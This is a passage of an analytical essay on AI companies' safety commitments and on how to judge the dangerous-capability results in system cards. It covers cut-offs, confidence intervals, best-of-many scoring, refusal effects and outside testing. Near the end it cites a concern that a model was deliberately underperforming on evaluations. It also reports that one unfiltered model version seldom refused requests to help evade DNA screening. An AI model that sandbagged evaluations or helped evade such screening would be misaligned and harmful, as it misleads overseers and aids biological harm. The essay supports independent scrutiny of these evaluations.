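Williams and Freund are most concerned about the end of the promise to pause. They argue that a pause would have shown everyone that Anthropic took the danger seriously, while a report that calls the risk unacceptably high and still defends the release would not. Anthropic also sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and companies that copied its old policy may now weaken theirs without adding any reports. Later in 2026, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin similarly charged that Anthropic had abandoned its commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about the risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, lists this charge among several complaints about the company.

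Anthropic's main answer is that one company cannot keep the world safe by stopping alone. If it paused while others continued, developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that RAND considers the highest level of security currently impossible. Anthropic could have kept its promises by defining future safeguards so loosely that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the policy's purpose. Under Version 3.1, the company can still pause whenever it sees fit. In reply to Calvin, chief executive Dario Amodei pointed to sacrifices the company had made, such as using very strict biology filters and delaying its Mythos model.

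The old promise was also weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point out that since 2024 a footnote had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protection. They think the company would probably never have paused, and they conclude that it is better to admit this than to leave in place a promise it would break.

The critics are right that the commitment is weaker, but graded evidence is not to blame. Anthropic began to report risk in more detail and, at the same time, stopped promising to pause. Its argument about competitors supports only the second change, and would apply even if every test result were perfectly clear. Its argument about ambiguous thresholds justifies acting without proof that a threshold has been crossed, but it doesn't justify giving up triggers. A company can still promise to delay a model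 once the estimated chance of catastrophe exceeds a stated figure, with an openly stated exception in case competitors are reckless.

The remaining promises to delay depend mostly on what other companies do. Anthropic will delay a model that crosses the automated-research threshold if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, or strong evidence that all its close competitors can show they have contained the risk. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds, so the promise will seldom require a delay.

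Anthropic has since been more cautious than these promises require. Later in 2026, it postponed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company had raised the standards it wanted to meet before training. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), the Financial Times reported in November that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. Techkoll's article is an AI-written summary, so this needs better confirmation.

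The postponement is good evidence that a company can slow down without a trigger, but not that it will do so next time, when it may have more to lose by waiting. Outsiders also cannot judge whether six weeks was enough. They could if Anthropic said in advance what level of estimated risk would make it wait, and put its estimate next to that figure in each Risk Report.

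## Checking a published evaluation result

Companies publish most of their test results in system cards, which can run to nearly 200 pages. A reader who wants to know what a verdict in one is worth can ask six questions:

1. Is there a stated cut-off, and did the company fix it before the test?
2. Are the score, the number of trials and an interval all there?
3. If the model tried each task several times, how did the company turn those attempts into one score?
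4. Is the test saturated, so that nearly every new model passes it?
5. How did earlier models score under the same conditions?
6. How did the company get from separate results to one verdict?

### Old cut-offs in new cards

An outsider can often check whether a company fixed a cut-off in advance by looking for it in an older system card. In May 2025, Anthropic used 80% on its long virology tasks as a cut-off for ruling in the capability that calls for Level 3 safeguards. The card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, has the same 80%, so Anthropic didn't change the number to suit this model. But it now calls a score above 80% "notable", which commits the company to much less than ruling the capability in.

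The cut-off did change for another test, in which the model designs DNA fragments that should assemble into a virus's genetic material and also get past the screening that DNA suppliers use. In 2025, Anthropic considered a model close to the threshold if it could evade at least one screening method and met most of the criteria for assembly. The 2026 card instead has a "low concern" level, which requires success with all ten pathogens in the test. Opus 5 succeeded with seven, so it was below even low concern, although it might well have counted as close to the threshold under the 2025 wording. Anthropic doubts that differences on this test carry over to real attempts, which may justify a more demanding level, but someone who reads only the 2026 card won't notice the change.

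### A score of 0.802 against a cut-off of 0.80

Opus 5 scored 0.802 on one of the virology tasks and 0.872 on the other. The card's text doesn't give the number of attempts or an interval for either score. If each attempt either passed or failed, a 95% interval around 0.802 would exclude the 0.80 cut-off only after about 150,000 attempts. The first score is therefore effectively at the cut-off, and saying that it "exceeds" the cut-off would be uninformative.

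The scores may also be slightly too high. Anthropic tested several snapshots, which are versions of the model saved during training, and reported the highest score on each test. If four snapshots are equally able and each score has a standard error of 4 points, the highest score will be about 4 points too high on average. Reporting the highest score is a sensible precaution for a company trying to rule out a capability, but it makes comparisons between models less reliable because testing more snapshots tends to raise the highest score.

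Refusals can push a score the other way. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) describes how OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-Rosalind-6, a version for approved laboratories, on a test of biological risk knowledge. The two have the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training, but GPT-Rosalind-6 refuses fewer questions.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Rosalind-6 |
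|---|---|---|
| Questions refused | 29.2% | 9.4% |
| Score with refusals counted as wrong | 63.3% | 78.3% |

If each model either always refuses a given question or never does, Astra was correct on about 89% of the questions it answered, and GPT-Rosalind-6 on about 86%. Almost all of the 15-point gap in their scores comes from the difference in their refusal rates.

OpenAI's indicative threshold on this test is 80%. The company also calculates a score that counts every refusal as correct, to estimate how much ability safety training might be hiding. GPT-Rosalind-6 gets 85.0% by this method, but falls below the threshold when refusals aren't counted as correct. The higher score is the right one to use for ruling out a capability, because an attacker may find a way around the refusals. Readers should check the refusal rate before taking reassurance from a low biology score.

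### Averages, best attempts and most frequent answers

OpenAI's percentages are based on the model's most frequent answer in 32 attempts at each question. Other evaluators average the attempts or count the best one. This choice can affect a score more than the difference between two models does, as these figures for a single question show.

| Share of attempts the model gets right | At least one of 30 attempts is right | Most frequent of 32 answers is right |
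|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | Under 1% |
| 30% | Nearly 100% | 1% |
| 60% | Nearly 100% | 87% |

The last column assumes that all the wrong answers are the same. If they differ, the right answer can be the most common even when the model gives it less than half the time.

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on creative biology questions written by SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks from AI. The questions were about unusual ways to engineer harmless organisms, and Anthropic hoped they would serve as a weak proxy for designing novel weapons. Opus 4 averaged 0.45 ± 0.08, but scored 0.81 when Anthropic took the best of 30 attempts at each question. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 0.37 and reached 0.74 on its best attempts. Comparing Sonnet 4's best attempts with Opus 4's average would make the weaker model look far ahead.

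Together, the two summaries show that Opus 4's success rate varied between questions. If its chance had been 45% on every question, it would have solved almost all of them within 30 attempts. The 0.81 means that it never solved about a fifth of the questions (assuming that each answer was either right or wrong), so it must have averaged about 56% on the others.

Anthropic considers the average more faithful here because these answers are hard to verify, and an attacker could not tell which of the 30 was correct. That is reasonable for someone working alone with a computer, but a well-equipped team could try several answers in a laboratory, so the relevant figure for that team lies between the average and the best-of-30 score. On the same card, Anthropic scored its long virology tasks by the best of five attempts, so its biology percentages aren't comparable.

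Gemini 3 Pro's score of 11 out of 12 on Google's hard cyberattack challenges is a best-of-many score too, because a challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded once in 10 to 200 attempts. A challenge that the model solves in 1% of attempts has a 10% chance of counting as solved after 10 attempts and an 87% chance after 200. Without the number of attempts at each challenge, a reader can't tell how reliably the model solves those 11.

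### When every model passes

A test can stop being useful because its cut-off is too low, even if scores still have room to rise. The Opus 5 card still uses the old cut-off of 22.1% as a mark of notable capability on the virology questions with images, though a Claude model had already passed it before Opus 4. Only the scores add new information. They are 0.47 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.56 for Mythos 5 and 0.59 for Opus 5, an improvement that would be hidden if the card reported only that each model was above the cut-off.

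A test can't measure further improvement once a model gets full marks. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built another version from 20 serious flaws that had only recently become public. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. A 20-item test gives only a rough score (10 successes would have a confidence interval from 30% to 70%). The two unreported flaws are stronger evidence of Astra's ability than the perfect score, because the model can't have memorised them.

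Keeping test material private also prevents memorisation, but private tests are often small. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, a test in which a model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. For this test, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics. If a model predicted 14 of the 21 outcomes correctly, the 95% interval for its success rate would run from 45% to 83%, which includes the 50% it could get by guessing. OpenAI calls the test exploratory, and it is not a sound basis for a verdict.

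### Comparing each model with the last

The creative biology test had no clear cut-off. Human experts had not yet taken it, although SecureBio's researchers expected them to score about 10%. Anthropic instead treated a score similar to Claude Sonnet 3.7's 0.41 ± 0.1 as weak evidence that a model was below the more dangerous of its two levels. Opus 4's score of 0.45 counted as such evidence. But if the ± figures are 95% margins, Opus 4's true score could be anywhere from 9 percentage points below Sonnet 3.7's to 17 above it.

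Anthropic warned that comparisons like this can have a "frog-boiling effect", in which gradual changes hide that a model has crossed an important threshold, so it did not treat the test as strong evidence. If each new model scored 4 points higher than the last, no single comparison would stand out from the noise, but after five models the score would have risen 20 points. A company can avoid this by comparing every model with the same early one and publishing the whole series of scores.

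Anthropic's verdicts on CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, carry the same risk. In July 2026, it decided that Opus 5 had not crossed CB-2, largely because Mythos 5, a stronger model, had not crossed it. Mythos 5.1 followed on 1 September, and Anthropic placed it below the threshold "with some uncertainty". Three weeks later, Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. Each step is reasonable, but if the first verdict was wrong, the later ones may well be too.

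Mythos 5.2 came out in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi quotes results from an exercise in which teams used the model to write research plans. Graders estimated that reproducing the plans without the model would take 15 working days, almost double the 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. No plan has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic again decided that the model had not crossed CB-2. thezvi agrees, but asks what higher number would have changed the verdict and doubts that the method will give warning of a real jump.

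Comparisons also need equal conditions. SecureBio's score for Astra on its World Class Bio test was first published as 61.6%. According to Infobae, OpenAI lowered it to 59.2% in October because Astra had been able to search the web during the original test and the models it was compared with had not. OpenAI (2026) had also revised Astra's scores on a set of health questions in September after finding a configuration error. Readers should check a card's change log and use the latest version, especially when two models' scores differ by only a few points.

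### From separate results to one verdict

The CB-2 verdict on Opus 5 shows that the published tests may have little to do with the outcome. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on Anthropic's automated biology tests, and slightly better on some. In a test of designing RNA sequences, with eight attempts per model, it beat the 75th percentile of 57 skilled people. In another, it predicted which altered virus shells would assemble better than a specialised protein model did. Anthropic had set both of these performance levels as marks of notable capability, and considered such skills necessary but not sufficient for the threat.

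A small experiment set the two models apart. Each had 24 hours and a budget of $10,000 to plan a campaign for designing 30 proteins that would bind to one target but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 in its single run. An early snapshot of Opus 5 had two runs, and delivered 17 unranked designs in one and nothing in the other. If the models were equally capable and one of the three runs succeeded, that run would be Mythos 5's a third of the time by chance. Opus 5 got stuck checking its own work in both runs, which is some further evidence of a real difference. Still, three runs are weak evidence for a conclusion about novel weapons, and Anthropic acknowledges that it has not done the experiment at scale.

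Anthropic also skipped expert red-teaming (attempts by specialists to draw out dangerous help) and trials with people, because it judged that Opus 5 did not go beyond Mythos 5. Skipping these tests saves months of work on a model that probably adds little risk, but it also leaves less evidence that could show the judgement was wrong.

A positive verdict can also rest on little evidence. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having crossed CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, because it is broadly more capable than older models that the company already treated that way. Anthropic says that nobody can be fully confident about this, and that it may discuss a threshold in less detail once the matching safeguards are in place. This is a sensible way to choose safeguards, but a journalist would be wrong to cite the verdict as proof that Opus 5 can help a novice make a weapon.

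OpenAI's reasoning is easier to follow in biology. After the adjustment for refusals, GPT-Rosalind-6 exceeded the indicative threshold on three of four tests, and OpenAI kept the model's "High" rating. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for tests used to assess "High" biological capabilities, tests used for "Critical" and tests that are only informative, so readers can at least see which results were meant to count towards which verdict.

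A published verdict may not show that the range of an estimate includes the threshold. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling of the rate of progress, and the company decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it. METR's estimate was for a different internal model of similar ability, and faster research may not raise the rate of progress by the same factor. Still, an estimate of 1.9 that could be as high as 3 is not enough to conclude with confidence that the factor is below 2.

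### The biology results compared

Here is what a reader can learn about several of these biology results.

| Result | Score | Attempts | Interval | Cut-off | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, creative biology | 0.45 (best of 30: 0.81) | 30 per question for the best score | ± 0.08 | None | Weak evidence against a large gain |
| Claude Opus 5, long virology tasks | 0.802 and 0.872 | Not in the text | Not in the text | 0.80 | Notable |
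| Claude Opus 5, RNA design | In a chart | 8 | Individual runs in a chart | 75th percentile of people, and the best person | Above the first |
| GPT-Rosalind-6, biological risk knowledge | 78.3% or 85.0% | 32 per question | None in Infobae's account | 80% | Above, after adjusting for refusals |

The test with the most complete figures has no cut-off, and the virology score closest to its cut-off is reported without an interval. Adding one sentence to each result would supply most of the missing information.

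Google's finding that Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold for biology does not apply to newer models. Google has since released four Gemini 4 models, three of them within nine days in November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). A reader should check which model a safety report covers before applying its findings to the current one.

### What outside testers can find

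An outsider with access to the model can run their own tests as well as check the published arithmetic. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several versions of OpenAI's model, including one without any biological safeguards. SecureBio found mixed changes in biological capability compared with earlier models, and no clear jump.

SecureBio's most important finding was about OpenAI's safeguards, which include training the model to refuse and adding separate filters. With the filters off, an early version rarely refused SecureBio's requests for help evading DNA screening, though earlier Astra models usually had. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every such request. Versions with the full safeguards had always refused, so a report on only those versions would not have shown the problem. A capability verdict of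 "High" would also have been the same before and after the fix.

SecureBio got access on 26 October. It delivered its first findings four days later and its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. This was enough time to find a fault and see it fixed, but not to run a laboratory trial lasting weeks. SecureBio also writes tests that the companies use. If one of those tests fails to measure an important ability, SecureBio may overlook it in its own assessment too.

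Reviewers can usefully question a result even when they have only the published card. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi objects that Anthropic's autonomy tests are fully saturated, so the verdict depends on general impressions. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* notes that the newer OpenAI model did slightly worse on the tests for the "High" biology level and slightly better overall on those for "Critical". thezvi worries that the model might be deliberately underperforming. Lower scores could also result from chance or a change in refusals. Confidence intervals and refusal rates for each test would help distinguish these explanations.

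### Results withheld for security

Some figures will never appear in a system card. The US agency responsible for nuclear security tests Claude models for nuclear and radiological risks, but it gives Anthropic only high-level results and guidance, without the details. Anthropic publishes none of what it receives.

Whether secrecy is justified depends on what the information would reveal. The test questions should usually stay private because some answers are dangerous and published tests soon end up in training data. Step-by-step results should usually stay private too, but a total score with its interval reveals much less.

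Published scores make it slightly easier for an attacker to choose which company's model to try first, but ratings such as "High" and public science benchmarks already give much the same information. Anthropic also publishes virology scores for several of its models in one paragraph. If a company thinks even a total score is too sensitive, it could publish the change since a fixed earlier model, or a grade on a four- or five-level scale with boundaries it set in advance.

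An auditor could check the rest. Before the test, the company would give the auditor its cut-offs and its rule for combining attempts. Afterwards, the auditor would see the full results and publish answers to the six questions without the sensitive figures. The auditor might write, for example, "The company did not change the cut-off, it made 50 attempts, and the interval includes the cut-off." Anthropic already shares its complete biology assessment with outside testing partners, so the main change would be letting them publish a judgement the company dislikes.
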